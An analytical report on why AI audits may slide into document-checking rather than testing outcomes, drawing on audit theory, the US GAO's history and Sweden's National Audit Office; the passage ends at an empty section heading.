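# Why AI audits drift toward checkbox compliance instead of testing whether systems work safely

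## Checking paperwork and testing results

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated standard. Some companies commission audits to reassure their customers, and some laws now require them. Accountants checked financial records for centuries before government auditors, including those at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), began to examine both whether officials had spent public money properly and whether the programmes it funded worked. Critics fear the opposite shift in AI auditing, with auditors confirming that a company has the right documents without finding out whether its systems are safe to use.

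In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and promises to keep a written policy on harmful advice. One auditor reads the policy, finds the medical director's signature and minutes of the required reviews, and reports that the company has kept its promise. A second auditor does not read the policy. She writes 500 questions like those patients ask, puts them to the chatbot and has two doctors assess the answers. She reports that 20 of the answers, or one in 25, are dangerous, including one that recommends aspirin to a patient who already takes a blood thinner.

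Both reports are true, and they conflict only if a reader takes each as an answer to the question "is this chatbot safe?", as a busy hospital manager may well do. The signature on the policy is not evidence about the chatbot's answers, and the dangerous answers don't prove that anyone ignored the policy, since the staff may have followed a poor policy exactly. Testing also has limits. Putting five hundred questions to this month's chatbot reveals little about next month's version, whereas a working procedure for catching errors would protect patients through every update. The mistake is to treat the document as proof that the procedure works.

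### The parts of an audit

National audit offices, known as supreme audit institutions, maintain a shared vocabulary for this through an international body called INTOSAI. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether "information or actual conditions" conform to established criteria. This definition covers the work of both of the chatbot's auditors.

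Auditors favor documents partly because someone else has already set the criterion, the standard against which an auditor judges what she finds. A criterion may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or accepted good practice, and INTOSAI expects the auditor to consider whether it is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable to the report's readers. The auditor who read the chatbot policy already had a criterion, because the company had promised a policy and she could check whether it existed. The auditor who tested the chatbot's answers had to create her own. She needed doctors to decide what counts as dangerous, and she still has no agreed figure for how many dangerous answers are too many.

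Evidence is the information an auditor uses to decide whether a criterion has been met. She can inspect records, watch people work, interview them, redo their calculations or repeat a procedure herself. INTOSAI requires enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person, and that evidence must be relevant, valid and reliable. A signed policy is excellent evidence that a policy exists, but it doesn't show whether people follow the policy or whether it works.

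The scope of an audit is the set of systems, risks, periods and questions it covers. Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states whether the thing examined meets the criteria. For limited assurance, she does less work and states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest a failure. No audit gives absolute assurance, and an auditor who could not obtain the evidence she needed on a central matter should decline to give an opinion.

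The standards also distinguish audits by who does the measuring, which matters a good deal for AI. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the audited organisation measures itself against the criteria and presents the result, which the auditor then checks. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the subject and criteria and does the measuring. If the chatbot company had counted its chatbot's dangerous answers and published a rate, an auditor could attest to that rate by checking the count. This would be a useful audit of results, but the company would have chosen the questions.

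### Financial, compliance and performance audits

Public auditors carry out three main kinds of audit. In a financial audit, they determine whether an entity's accounts follow the applicable reporting rules and are free of material misstatement. In a compliance audit, they determine whether activities, transactions or information follow the "authorities" that govern the entity, which include laws, regulations, budget resolutions, codes and agreed terms. In a performance audit, or value-for-money audit, they examine whether a programme or institution is economical, efficient and effective, and whether it could improve. According to INTOSAI, financial audits are always attestation engagements, performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements, and compliance audits may be either or both. An audit office can combine the three kinds in one audit.

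Economy, efficiency and effectiveness are called the "three Es". The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which helps audit offices apply the standards, explains all three in its *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026). Economy means keeping down the cost of resources of suitable quality, for example by getting the best price for a ministry's consultants. Efficiency means getting the most from those resources. An auditor can judge it only by comparison, for instance by checking a training scheme's cost per job created against the cost elsewhere. Effectiveness means meeting the objectives set and achieving the intended results.

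Effectiveness is the hardest to audit. IDI gives the example of an education ministry that wants school leavers to fill expected gaps in the workforce. An auditor can check outputs by counting the students who leave with the target qualifications. Checking outcomes is harder, because the auditor has to find out whether the gap in the labour market has changed and whether the programme changed it. The most sophisticated way to do that is to compare people the policy reached with a similar group it did not reach. IDI concedes that auditors often cannot do so, and that they commonly settle for asking whether the policy's assumptions are plausible or whether the ministry hit its targets. So even a performance audit that doesn't rely on a checklist can fall back on easier questions than whether the policy worked.

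Safety is not one of the three Es, so an audit based on them covers safety only if someone has stated it as an aim of the programme or product, or if the auditor uses an outside benchmark. A chatbot company whose only stated aim was to shorten telephone queues could do well in a narrow audit of effectiveness even if its product harmed patients.

Whether an audit is a compliance audit or a performance audit depends on its criterion, though, not on how much of its evidence comes from paperwork. If a regulation capped a chatbot's dangerous answers at one in a thousand, a compliance auditor would have to test the chatbot. Performance audits can also be reduced to checking paperwork, and IDI warns auditors not to let them become a "box-ticking" exercise. Its example is an audit of how a ministry buys official vehicles. Checking that staff followed the purchasing procedures is a fair start, but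 the auditor should then find out how often the vehicles stand unused, whether the ministry paid a fair price and whether hiring them would cost less. From here on, outcome testing means gathering evidence on what a system or programme does in use, rather than on the documents that describe it.

### First, second and third parties

People also classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited, but they use the terms inconsistently. They generally agree that a first-party audit is one an organisation carries out on itself. In ISO usage, a customer carries out a second-party audit on a supplier, and an independent body such as a certification company carries out a third-party audit, usually paid for by the company seeking the certificate. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which a third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation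 whose system it examines, so a consultancy hired by an AI company would not qualify.

The disagreement is more about money and loyalty than about words, because a company that advertises a "third-party audit" benefits from the strict meaning even though its audit often meets only the loose one. This report uses the loose meaning, which is any audit by a body outside the organization being audited, because it covers more existing audits. Each mention of a third-party audit also identifies who paid for it.

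### Why auditors might turn to records

The best-known explanation of why audits drift towards checking documents comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), Power traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that those demands were hard to reconcile with what auditors can do. He had watched British governments extend the methods of financial audit to hospitals, schools and universities.

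Power's argument starts from the fact that no auditor can sit in on every consultation in a hospital. She looks at a sample, or she looks at how the hospital supervises itself, checking who signs off a treatment, who reviews mistakes, and whether the reviews took place. Power calls the second approach a "systems audit". *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of the 1994 essay in which Power first set out his thesis, quotes his description of the auditor inspecting the auditee's self-monitoring "rather than the real time practices of the auditee".

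Managers at the audited organisation then learn what the auditor will want to see and create it, including logs, indicators, signed forms and committees that keep minutes. This need not be dishonest, and some of it may improve the work, but it takes time and changes what the organisation pays attention to. Eventually people treat the records as a substitute for the work they describe, and performance, in a phrase of Power's that Maltby also quotes, "is reduced to the possibility of being audited". A hospital with full records passes, and those who read the result take it as evidence of how the patients are doing.

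Power thought that scandals would not end people's faith in audits. When an audit fails, the usual response is to order another. In his account, the public generally believes that an audit provides more assurance than it does, and neither auditors nor regulators have much reason to correct that impression. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectation, and regulators can point to the audits as a sign that someone is keeping watch.

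This drift ends in ritualism, which means keeping up the procedures of oversight while losing sight of the goal they were meant to serve. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word in the 1930s for people who cling to rules after giving up on their aims, and researchers who study regulation later applied it to nursing home inspection. Ritualism differs from fraud because every entry in the records may be accurate. It also differs from ordinary compliance, in which people follow a procedure for its intended purpose. A nurse may fill in a chart because the next shift needs it or only because an inspector will look, and it is hard to tell which from the chart.

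### What the critics said

Power's thesis spread far beyond accounting, and Maltby thought it had done so because of its rhetoric. She complained mainly of Power's "aversion to empirics": he seldom examined what auditors do in a particular organisation, and he treated very different activities as one because they shared the word "audit". She pointed to a study of public management in eight countries, in which Christopher Hood and colleagues found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called Power's thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means collecting only cases in which an effect occurred and then concluding that it generally occurs.

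Maltby also had counter-examples. Safety standards for electrical goods help to identify products that could electrocute people, even if they also serve the standards industry. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in an audit that Nike had paid for, reported lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. Power's account also leaves out the investors, employees and patients who know they would gain from better audits. Maltby ended by suggesting that complaints about the audit society came largely from professionals who resented having to account for themselves. Their motives don't show whether the complaints are right. The Nike case is harder for Power to answer, because an auditor paid by the company under audit looked at real conditions and reported bad ones. But it is a single case chosen because it fits her argument, which is the same objection she makes against Power.

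Power replied to critics more than once, first in a 2000 essay called "Second Thoughts". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found: too much attention to Britain, the sampling problem, and the lack of any theory of how audits have their effects and persist. He responds by pointing to a model he developed about two decades after the book.

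In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) builds a model on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an accountant trace a figure in the accounts back to the original receipt. People first turn their work into "primary traces", simple, standardised records such as a checklist or a log entry. The organisation then combines these into an account of its performance, such as a score or ranking. Power focuses on how this affects the people who make the traces. At first they comply because they must, and they say openly that the records miss the point. As this becomes routine, they stop rejecting the records and try to improve them. Finally, they take the records for the facts of performance and produce more of them unprompted.

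His example is a university researcher who gets an email from a chief executive thanking her for work that helped his company. She is pleased but thinks little more of it. Then her university has to report on the "impact" of its research, an idea she distrusts, and her dean presses her to write a case study around the email. The case study earns the top score, and colleagues start asking her for advice. A few years later, she has come to believe in such emails, and she asks for them and files them for inspection.

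This recognisable account supplies the missing mechanism but not the missing evidence. Power calls the researcher's story "stylized but not entirely fictional", and a story written to fit a model cannot show how often the process runs to completion. Power is more careful here than in the book in two ways. He allows that the process can stall, particularly where people make records rarely and have other ways of judging their work. He also no longer treats the result as necessarily bad, because an organisation may ignore a value such as sustainability until somebody starts to keep records of it. The same could hold for chatbot safety, since a company that has to log every dangerous answer will at least know that such answers occur.

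### The warning about AI

Several writers expect AI audits to develop as Power described. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called the problem "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), written for the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank. The term, modeled on greenwashing, means using a weak audit to make a doubtful product look sound. They argued that audits without clear standards would give false assurance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account and reported similar worries from respondents in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024).

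Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, argues that as algorithms spread through the organisations under audit, auditors must use algorithms too, and the audit may end up as one more app attached to the auditee's systems. The auditor's evidence would then no longer be independent of the organisation she is checking, and the underlying algorithms would still be beyond human comprehension. The lack of comprehension is perhaps less serious for the chatbot, since a doctor can recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how the software produced it. But the loss of independence applies fully, because the auditor who put 500 questions to the chatbot reached it through the company's own servers and had to trust that patients were getting the same version.

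These are all predictions, made by people who had good reasons but few finished AI audits to examine. Testing them requires cases, including some in which auditors moved towards testing results. Leaving those out would repeat the sampling error that Hood and his colleagues found in Power's work. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who chooses and pays the auditor? An auditor whom the auditee hires can lose the next contract over a bad report, although Ernst & Young's work for Nike is a reminder that she may write one anyway.
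2. Who sets the scope? Had the chatbot company been able to rule out questions about combining medicines, the aspirin answer would never have come to light.
3. What is the criterion? It may be a rule, a documented procedure or a measured result, and where nobody has fixed an acceptable result the auditor has to defend one of her own.
4. What evidence can the auditor reach? Documents are easy for a company to hand over. Access to the working system, or to records of what it told real patients, is another matter.
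5. What follows from a bad finding? INTOSAI expects public auditors to go back and check whether the auditee has dealt with the problem. A private auditor may have no such duty, and a company that is free to file the report away can leave the chatbot exactly as it was.

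## The US GAO: from vouchers to program results

The US Congress created the General Accounting Office (GAO) in 1921 to find out how the executive branch was spending public money. It was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004. Until the end of the Second World War, GAO clerks checked individual payments against the rules. GAO then turned to how agencies managed their money, and from the late 1960s it also examined whether government programmes achieved their aims. This shift towards examining results is the opposite of the drift that Power described.

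The main account of the change comes from inside GAO. *The Evolution of the General Accounting Office* (Havens, 1990) divides the history into three eras. Harry Havens was a senior GAO official who had run its programme analysis division in the 1970s, so he was describing a change he had helped to make. He took most of the history from the scholar Frederick Mosher, whose book *The GAO* (1979) uses much the same periods, so their agreement adds little support. *GAO History 1921-1991* (Trask, 1991) is a better check on Havens because it draws on letters, annual reports and records of hearings, although it also cites Mosher. Roger Trask was GAO's chief historian, so his account isn't independent of GAO either.

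### Checking every payment

A voucher is a document that supports a payment, such as a railway's bill for moving army freight. Government departments sent their vouchers to GAO, where clerks compared each one with what Havens calls "an elaborate set of rules" for the use of public funds. This was a very pure form of compliance auditing. The clerks used the law as their criterion and a paper document as their evidence, and if they found a problem, GAO could refuse to approve the payment.

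GAO officially took no view on whether a payment was wise, but its first head, the lawyer J. Raymond McCarl, thought President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal was full of wasteful spending and clashed with the administration over it. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes pencilled "To take pictures, you damned fool" in reply when GAO's auditors asked how his department intended to use a camera it had bought.

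The departments could not choose or dismiss their auditor. The president appoints GAO's head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, for a single 15-year term. Only impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress can remove him, and by 1990 Congress had never tried either. Congress paid for GAO's work, and the 1921 law also gave GAO the right to see the departments' records and required it to carry out investigations Congress ordered.

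The system broke down during the war. Trask reports that GAO received 26 million vouchers in 1943 and 61 million in 1944. By 1945 it had over 14,000 staff, most of them audit clerks, and a backlog of 35 million unchecked vouchers.

GAO tried to clear part of the backlog with a fast audit of freight bills, then dismissed many of the examiners who had worked on it. Some of them told Congress that GAO had merely stamped many of the vouchers as audited, which is worse than ritualism because it creates a false record. After embarrassing hearings, GAO had to hire or rehire examiners and audit the bills again, and they found millions of dollars in overcharges, mainly by railroads.

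### From payments to controls

In 1947 Comptroller General Lindsay Warren agreed with the Treasury secretary and the president's budget director that departments would check their own vouchers, while GAO would set accounting principles and examine whether the departments' financial procedures and controls were adequate. Congress put the arrangement into law in 1950. Large numbers of clerks left, and by the time Warren retired in 1954 GAO had only about 6,000 staff, a growing share of them trained accountants.

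When GAO handed the checking of vouchers to the departments, it moved to what Power calls a systems audit. That change alone did not bring GAO closer to testing results, because it could have spent the next twenty years confirming that each department had a procedure for checking vouchers.

A second job, auditing the government's corporations, moved GAO towards examining the work itself. Congress assigned it this job in 1945, when there were more than 100 such corporations, including lenders and a railway company. GAO set up a new division and recruited certified public accountants, who worked where the corporations kept their records, took samples instead of checking every transaction, and questioned whether managers had made sensible decisions.

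Victor Lowe, who joined the division in 1949, described its effect on the auditors in GAO's *The Civil Division, 1956-1972* (1992), a group interview with three retired managers. He said auditors working inside these large operations could not help seeing how small the accounting problems were compared with the operating ones. A friend of his compared accounting work to dipping a bucket into Niagara Falls now and then to count what was in it, while boulders, houses and trees went over the edge. Lowe was remembering events from four decades earlier, but the records Trask uses also show that the corporation audits led to Warren's "comprehensive audit" of 1949, which examined whether an agency was carrying out its programmes as Congress had authorised and using its assets efficiently. The new audit was still largely a check on authority and control, but it examined much more than vouchers.

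### The Holifield hearings

Joseph Campbell, who followed Warren, was the first certified public accountant to run GAO, and he modelled it on the accounting firms of the time. His auditors became known for their reports on defence contracts. They accused contractors of overcharging, named those they held responsible and called for refunds. They sent Congress 36 such reports in fiscal year 1963 and 57 in 1965, with titles using phrases like "excessive overpricing". On GAO's recommendation, the Navy suspended more than $4 million in payments to the Westinghouse Electric Company.

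The contractors and the Defense Department objected. In 1965 Chet Holifield, a California congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, held 11 days of hearings on GAO's methods. Havens, citing a former congressional aide who later worked at GAO, writes that other members from California had pressed Holifield to act at the urging of contractors. Interviewed two decades later, Holifield remembered little about the episode.

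GAO made substantial concessions. It agreed to stop naming officials it thought should face discipline, to stop mentioning in its reports the cases it had sent to the Justice Department, and to ask for voluntary refunds less often. A Defense Department official noted with approval that GAO had also cancelled some draft reports and chosen titles that attracted less publicity. Representative Bob Dole of Kansas objected, writing that GAO was an arm of Congress and that Congress should not "disarm" it.

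Havens thought the hearings probably made GAO much less aggressive towards contractors and almost certainly hastened Campbell's retirement that summer. Trask is more cautious on both points. He found no evidence that anything other than illness made Campbell leave, and he gives two other reasons for the drop in contract audits. Since 1962 a law had required contractors to certify the cost figures they gave the government, and a new Defense Contract Audit Agency was taking over much of the detailed work. Campbell's successor believed these changes mattered more than the Holifield hearings. They may well explain why GAO did fewer contract audits, but they don't explain why it stopped naming officials or softened its report titles.

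The contractors did not choose GAO, pay it or set its scope, and GAO had a legal right to many of their records. They still influenced it through Congress, which it served. GAO said it would now look for the basic causes of waste instead of reporting one instance after another, and Trask thinks the hearings helped push it towards broader studies, such as reviews of major weapons programmes. These audits were more ambitious, not a retreat into paperwork, but they were less likely to end with a particular company having to pay money back.

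### Asking whether programmes worked

President Lyndon Johnson chose Elmer Staats to replace Campbell in 1966. Staats was an economist who had spent most of his career at the Bureau of the Budget, where officials had begun to use formal analysis of programmes to decide how to spend money. He believed that Congress could use the same kind of analysis to oversee the executive branch, and that GAO should supply it.

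Congress gave him an opportunity the following year, when it was considering the future of Johnson's "war on poverty", a group of new programmes that included job training, preschool education and grants to community organisations. Senator Winston Prouty of Vermont later recalled how hard it had been to get facts about the programmes at hearings, where witnesses usually answered, "Give us more money and we will do a better job." Prouty's amendment to the 1967 poverty legislation directed the Comptroller General to determine how efficiently agencies ran the programmes and how far the programmes achieved the objectives in the law. These questions covered efficiency and effectiveness, two of the three Es.

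Staats put about 250 auditors on the job. They examined programmes at selected sites, analysed the available data and reviewed earlier evaluations. GAO also hired three firms, one to do economic and statistical studies, one to review the agencies' information systems and one to interview programme participants. Consultants in education, health and job training helped develop criteria.

Gregory Ahart, one of the managers responsible, explained in a speech that GAO (1969) printed in its staff quarterly that criteria were a serious problem. The law stated broad aims, but nobody had decided what level of achievement would count as success. Much of the data was missing or unreliable, and some results would take years to appear. Other programmes and changes in local wages and employment affected the same people, so an auditor who found that a former trainee had a job could not be sure that the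 training was the reason. Ahart concluded that the programmes' achievements could be assessed "only in judgmental terms".

The report came out in March 1969, and GAO followed it with more than 50 supplementary reports on particular places and topics. GAO found that job programmes had done little to improve later employment and earnings. It doubted that the results of the Job Corps, a training scheme for young people, justified the cost. Head Start, the preschool programme, had benefited children but had not involved enough of their parents. The council meant to coordinate the whole effort had never worked effectively.

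Much of the report was about administration, though. The *Journal of Accountancy* observed that the report's main recommendations concerned management techniques. The agency answered Congress's question about efficiency more fully than the one about results. Even so, GAO found that a training programme was doing little for its trainees, which it could not have learned by checking vouchers.

The report was mostly well received. An association of community development workers, which had thought GAO rather callous about social problems, called it a "reasonable and honest effort". Senator Walter Mondale asked whether auditors should be making political judgements, or judgements that needed expertise in fields such as health and education. Havens thought the exercise had shown that GAO could examine politically sensitive programmes "without great risk to the institution", provided it did the work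 carefully.

Congress then made such work permanent. A 1970 law required GAO to analyse the results of government programmes, including by cost-benefit studies, either at Congress's request or on its own initiative. In 1972, GAO published auditing standards for every level of American government that covered whether programmes achieved their objectives as well as whether they complied with the law. A 1974 law required GAO to develop methods for measuring programme performance and to set up an office for programme evaluation, and allowed it to hire outside experts.

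By the 1980s, some of this work tested outcomes directly. In 1981 Congress cut back Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a benefit for poor families, and asked GAO how the cuts had affected the families. Existing data could not establish cause and effect, so GAO's staff went to five sites, collected thousands of case records and interviewed hundreds of people who had lost the benefit. They found that the programme's caseload and cost had fallen and that the families had lost significant income, but saw no sign that people had quit work to get the benefit back. Havens presents this study as an example of how GAO approached difficult questions, so it was probably among the better ones.

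These changes gave GAO a much wider scope, but its findings had less direct force. It could block a payment in the 1920s, but in the 1980s it could only tell Congress what it had found and recommend a remedy.

### Working for Congress

Havens's figures show how much more Congress came to use GAO.

| Year | Share of GAO's work | What the share measures | Times GAO officials testified |
|---|---|---|---|
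| 1969 | No more than 10% | Reports written in response to congressional requests | 24 |
| 1977 | 35% | Staff resources used on requests and on audits required by law | 111 |
| 1988 | 80 to 100%, depending on the subject | Resources used in responding to specific congressional requests | Well over 200 |

The percentages cannot form a single trend, because the first measures reports and the other two measure resources. A brief letter about a purchase and the summary of the poverty review would each count as one report, although the review occupied about 250 auditors. The 1977 figure also explicitly includes audits that the law required. Testimony is a more consistent measure, and it rose steeply too. But none of these figures separates requests about results from requests about other matters, such as how the army orders spare parts.

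Havens recognized that a committee might want a report to support a position it had already taken, or might set a deadline that GAO could meet only by cutting corners. He answered that GAO had safeguards. Its staff negotiated each request with the committee before starting work ("no hatchet jobs, please"), and senior managers reviewed the plan. A colleague checked every number and factual statement in the draft against the evidence. The audited agency normally got a chance to comment, and GAO published the agency's comments with the report. GAO also discussed its own priorities with committee staff, so some requests were for work it already wanted to do.

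These measures protect well against a biased or careless report, but less well against pressure on the office as a whole. *The Half-hearted GAO*, an article subtitled "Congress Gets What It Wants", complained that Staats had "gracefully acquiesced" when Holifield suggested that GAO be more constructive, avoid words like "overcharge" and respect the privacy of business. It pointed out that GAO answered to the House Government Operations Committee, which authorised its budget. Holifield's subcommittee was part of that committee.

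The safeguards also cannot make Congress act on GAO's warnings. Havens mentions in a footnote that GAO and the housing department's inspector general had warned for years about weak management at the department. The committees did not follow up until a scandal broke in 1989. GAO could also be criticized for reserving time for work it chose itself. In 1985 Jack Brooks, who had defended GAO against Holifield twenty years earlier and now chaired the Government Operations Committee, complained that GAO gave requests from Congress lower priority than audits it had started itself. The Comptroller General disputed some of his complaints but ordered changes to make GAO more responsive.

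The pressure grew in the 1990s, after Havens had written. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit body, studied GAO for a congressional committee. GAO noted in its reply that the academy found no evidence that GAO had steered its research to suit partisan interests. But the academy also thought that GAO damaged its credibility when it advocated policies, according to Washington Technology's *When the GAO Gets In Over Its Head* (1994). The Congressional Research Service's *GAO* reports that Congress then held hearings on the agency's role and afterwards cut its budget and staff, partly because of criticism of GAO's perceived orientation. Havens's view that evaluating sensitive programmes carried no great risk now looks too hopeful. An auditor who reports that a programme doesn't work may anger many members of Congress, a greater risk than annoying the official who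 signed an improper voucher.

### What caused the changes

Five causes could explain why GAO moved toward auditing program results: its workload was impossible, the Comptroller General had a long and secure term, it had a leader from outside accounting, Congress asked about results, and it recruited from other professions.

The workload explains why GAO stopped checking vouchers, but it does little to explain program evaluation, which began about twenty years after the backlog. Even in the 1940s, the backlog showed only that GAO could not go on as before. An overloaded office may keep its old method and do it badly, as the freight audit shows.

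The 15-year term cannot have been enough to cause either change, because it had been in place since 1921 and McCarl checked vouchers for all 15 years of his. The term may have helped once a change was under way, since Staats had until 1981 to carry his through. Havens credits it with letting GAO sustain a long-term policy, but he is referring to the recruitment of women and minorities.

The effect of Staats's background is harder to judge. He was not an accountant, but neither was McCarl, and an accountant, Charles Bowsher, extended the programme work after 1981. Trask also finds that GAO gradually paid more attention to programme objectives under Campbell, the accountant who preceded Staats. If anything in Staats's career made the difference, it was probably his experience analysing programmes at the Bureau of the Budget rather than his lack of accounting training.

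The case for Congress's role is stronger. Under the Prouty amendment, GAO had to determine whether programmes were achieving their objectives, which it could not do by checking compliance. Prouty attributed the amendment to his committee's frustration with the hearings, not to any prompting from GAO. But Staats already wanted to do this kind of work, and most of the growth in requests came after GAO had shown that it could. Congress's demand for evaluations and GAO's ability to produce them probably reinforced each other.

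GAO's recruitment from other fields came too late to start its shift toward reviewing program results. In the early 1960s almost all of its professional staff had backgrounds in accounting. It began hiring widely from other fields in 1967, the year of the Prouty amendment, and by 1977 about 60 percent of its professional staff had joined as accountants or auditors. The poverty review therefore relied on the auditors GAO already had, with help from contractors and consultants. The later hiring of economists, statisticians and others better explains why GAO kept doing such work and could attempt something like the 1981 benefits study.

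The most likely explanation is that Congress's question set off the second change and that Staats, with a long term ahead of him and a growing range of specialists, made it last. The history of one office cannot establish this, because it doesn't show what GAO would have done under Campbell with the same amendment, or under Staats without it. It can still show that a supposed cause was present for decades without producing the effect, as the 15-year term was, or that it arrived after the effect had begun. The new leader, the new mandate, the wider recruitment and the retreat from contract audits all arrived within about two years, so their effects are very hard to separate. GAO is also a selected case, because people study it for having changed. Separating the causes requires comparing GAO with audit offices that had some of the same advantages but turned out differently, such as Sweden's,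 whose performance auditors often ended up checking rules.

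## Sweden's National Audit Office: performance audits that checked rules

Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, has several of the advantages that might explain why GAO turned towards auditing results. Its leaders hold secure posts, it has a legal right to the information it needs, and nobody outside the office can tell it what to examine. It also calls much of its work performance audit, yet in its first eight years most of these audits dealt with administration, control systems or the wording of official goals. Two-thirds checked to some extent whether officials had followed rules, and very few measured what a programme had achieved.

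The Swedish parliament created the National Audit Office in 2003 by merging two audit bodies. One belonged to the government it audited, and the other was a group of members of parliament with a small staff. *The New NAO in Sweden* (Ahlbäck Öberg and Bringselius, 2010) describes independence as the main aim of the reform. Parliament appointed three Auditors General to run the new office, and the constitution protected their jobs and the office's funding. They alone decided what to audit, how to audit it and what to conclude. The office cannot punish anyone, so it depends on others to act on its reports.

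### What the audits examined

In *Svensk effektivitetsrevision i Riksrevisionens regi* ("Swedish performance audit under Riksrevisionen"), the accounting researchers Öhman, Grönlund and Svärdsten (2012) classified all 206 performance audits that the office published from 2003 to 2010. They sorted the audits into eight types by what each mainly examined, and graded how far each checked compliance with laws, rules, directives and policies (not at all, to some extent or to a great extent).

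| Type of audit | What the auditors examined | Audits | Audits with a great deal of rule-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | The cost of resources | 14 | 2 |
| Efficiency | Output compared with the resources used | 7 | 0 |
| Effectiveness | Progress towards goals, and outcomes | 7 | 1 |
| Systems | Processes that support and control the main work | 27 | 9 |
| Administration | Coordination, monitoring and reporting | 88 | 11 |
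| Goals | Whether goals were clear, consistent and achievable | 36 | 7 |
| Policy | Value for money from particular political initiatives | 7 | 0 |
| Other | Anything else | 18 | 16 |

Only 28 audits fell under the three Es, and only seven of those looked at goals and outcomes. In all, 139 audits contained some rule-checking, including 48 that contained a great deal. (In the published table, the numbers for the separate types add up to two fewer than the totals, both in the last column and overall.) Fewer than a third of the reports included economic calculations by the office itself. Auditors can assess some results without such calculations, but they can hardly judge economy or efficiency.

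In the 36 audits of goals, the auditors asked whether the government had set clear and consistent goals. They could answer that without finding out whether anyone had met the goals, so these audits were further from outcome testing than they sound. Most of the 18 audits in the last group were plain compliance audits, on subjects such as entertainment expenses and agencies' annual reports.

The classification required considerable judgement. Fredrik Svärdsten, one of the three researchers, reprinted their earlier article on the first 150 audits in his doctoral thesis, *Constituting performance* (Svärdsten Nymans, 2012). Each researcher classified every report separately, focusing on its questions, purpose and conclusions, and the three then discussed their differences until they agreed. They argued most over whether an audit belonged to more than one type and which type dominated. They gave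 32 of the 150 audits more than one type, which made the three Es slightly more prominent but didn't change the ranking of the types. They also discussed doubtful cases with the office's staff and made minor adjustments. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to tell how closely another team's results would have matched theirs.

The article and the later report together show roughly how the audits changed over time, although the researchers regraded a few early ones. Of the 150 audits through the end of 2008, 42 contained a great deal of rule-checking, compared with at most six of the next 56. About two-thirds of the audits in both periods contained at least some, so the office still checked rules, but less intensively. The share of audits on the three Es rose from 12 percent to about 18 percent, and the share on administration rose from 40 percent to half.

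### Judging results without a benchmark

The 28 audits of the three Es show why auditors might avoid such work. Svärdsten Nymans and two colleagues reread them to see how the auditors decided whether performance was good or poor. The auditors seldom gave a verdict on their own authority, and instead looked for support from an official target, a recognised method, an expert opinion or a comparison with a similar organisation.

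The auditors sometimes found a clear criterion. For a 2004 audit of asylum applications, they could use the government's statement that no case awaiting a first decision should be more than six months old. But when they audited the public employment service in 2006, they admitted that they had no definition of an effective employment service. They compared its local offices and treated those that filled the most jobs as the most efficient, which could not show whether the service as a whole was effective. In a 2009 audit of government agencies that had moved to new locations, they found that users were satisfied, but nobody had measured satisfaction before the moves, so they couldn't say what difference the moves had made.

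A 2006 audit of employment subsidies went further. The auditors asked employers whether they would have hired the same people without a subsidy, and whether subsidised workers had taken jobs from others. They put the net effect at 24 percent and called it low, but did not say what would have been high enough.

These difficulties help explain why there were few audits of results, but not why the new office emphasized rules more than its predecessors had.

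### The dispute inside the office

Much of that emphasis came from the Auditors General. Louise Bringselius, a management scholar at Lund University, followed the office from the year before the merger. She and the political scientist Shirin Ahlbäck Öberg drew on 92 interviews and three staff surveys. They report that in the office's first year, the Auditors General announced that performance audits would be based on formal norms and would help parliament hold someone responsible when things went wrong. One Auditor General said in an interview that an audit should check whether the government had done what it was supposed to do, rather than serve as research or a general investigation, and that employees unhappy with that approach would have to leave.

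Many auditors objected that this was compliance audit, which they considered simpler than performance audit, and that parliament had not asked for it. They also doubted that the Auditors General, none of whom had a background in performance audit, could judge its quality. Managers gave the auditors templates but could not explain how to use them. Many auditors followed the templates only as a ritual, ignoring them until the end of an audit and then pasting their text in.

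Only 22 percent of the staff expressed confidence in the Auditors General in both 2004 and 2008. But the staff were also unhappy about pay, job titles, the organisation of departments and a slow review process, so the surveys don't measure opposition to rule-checking alone. Ahlbäck Öberg and Bringselius side with the auditors, but the Auditors General had a reasonable aim, since a report that holds nobody responsible is easy to ignore.

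The office's reports were easy to ignore. Until 2011 they went to a board of members of parliament, which decided whether to pass them on. From 2004 to 2010 the board archived more than a fifth of them and forwarded about two-fifths for information only, according to figures in Bringselius (2015), *In the Absence of a Public Accounts Committee*. The office came to rely on the media for attention. Bringselius suggests that this lack of influence may have encouraged compliance audit. That seems plausible, because a broken rule makes a simpler news story than a doubtful estimate of efficiency.

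The researchers who classified the audits suggest another cause, which is that the new office could audit the government itself. Of its first 150 performance audits, 131 did so, often questioning whether ministers had followed the rules. This probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why the Auditors General told their staff to work from formal norms.

Independence didn't prevent any of this, because it protected the Auditors General whether they chose to concentrate on rules or measure results.

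### Rules and administration in other countries

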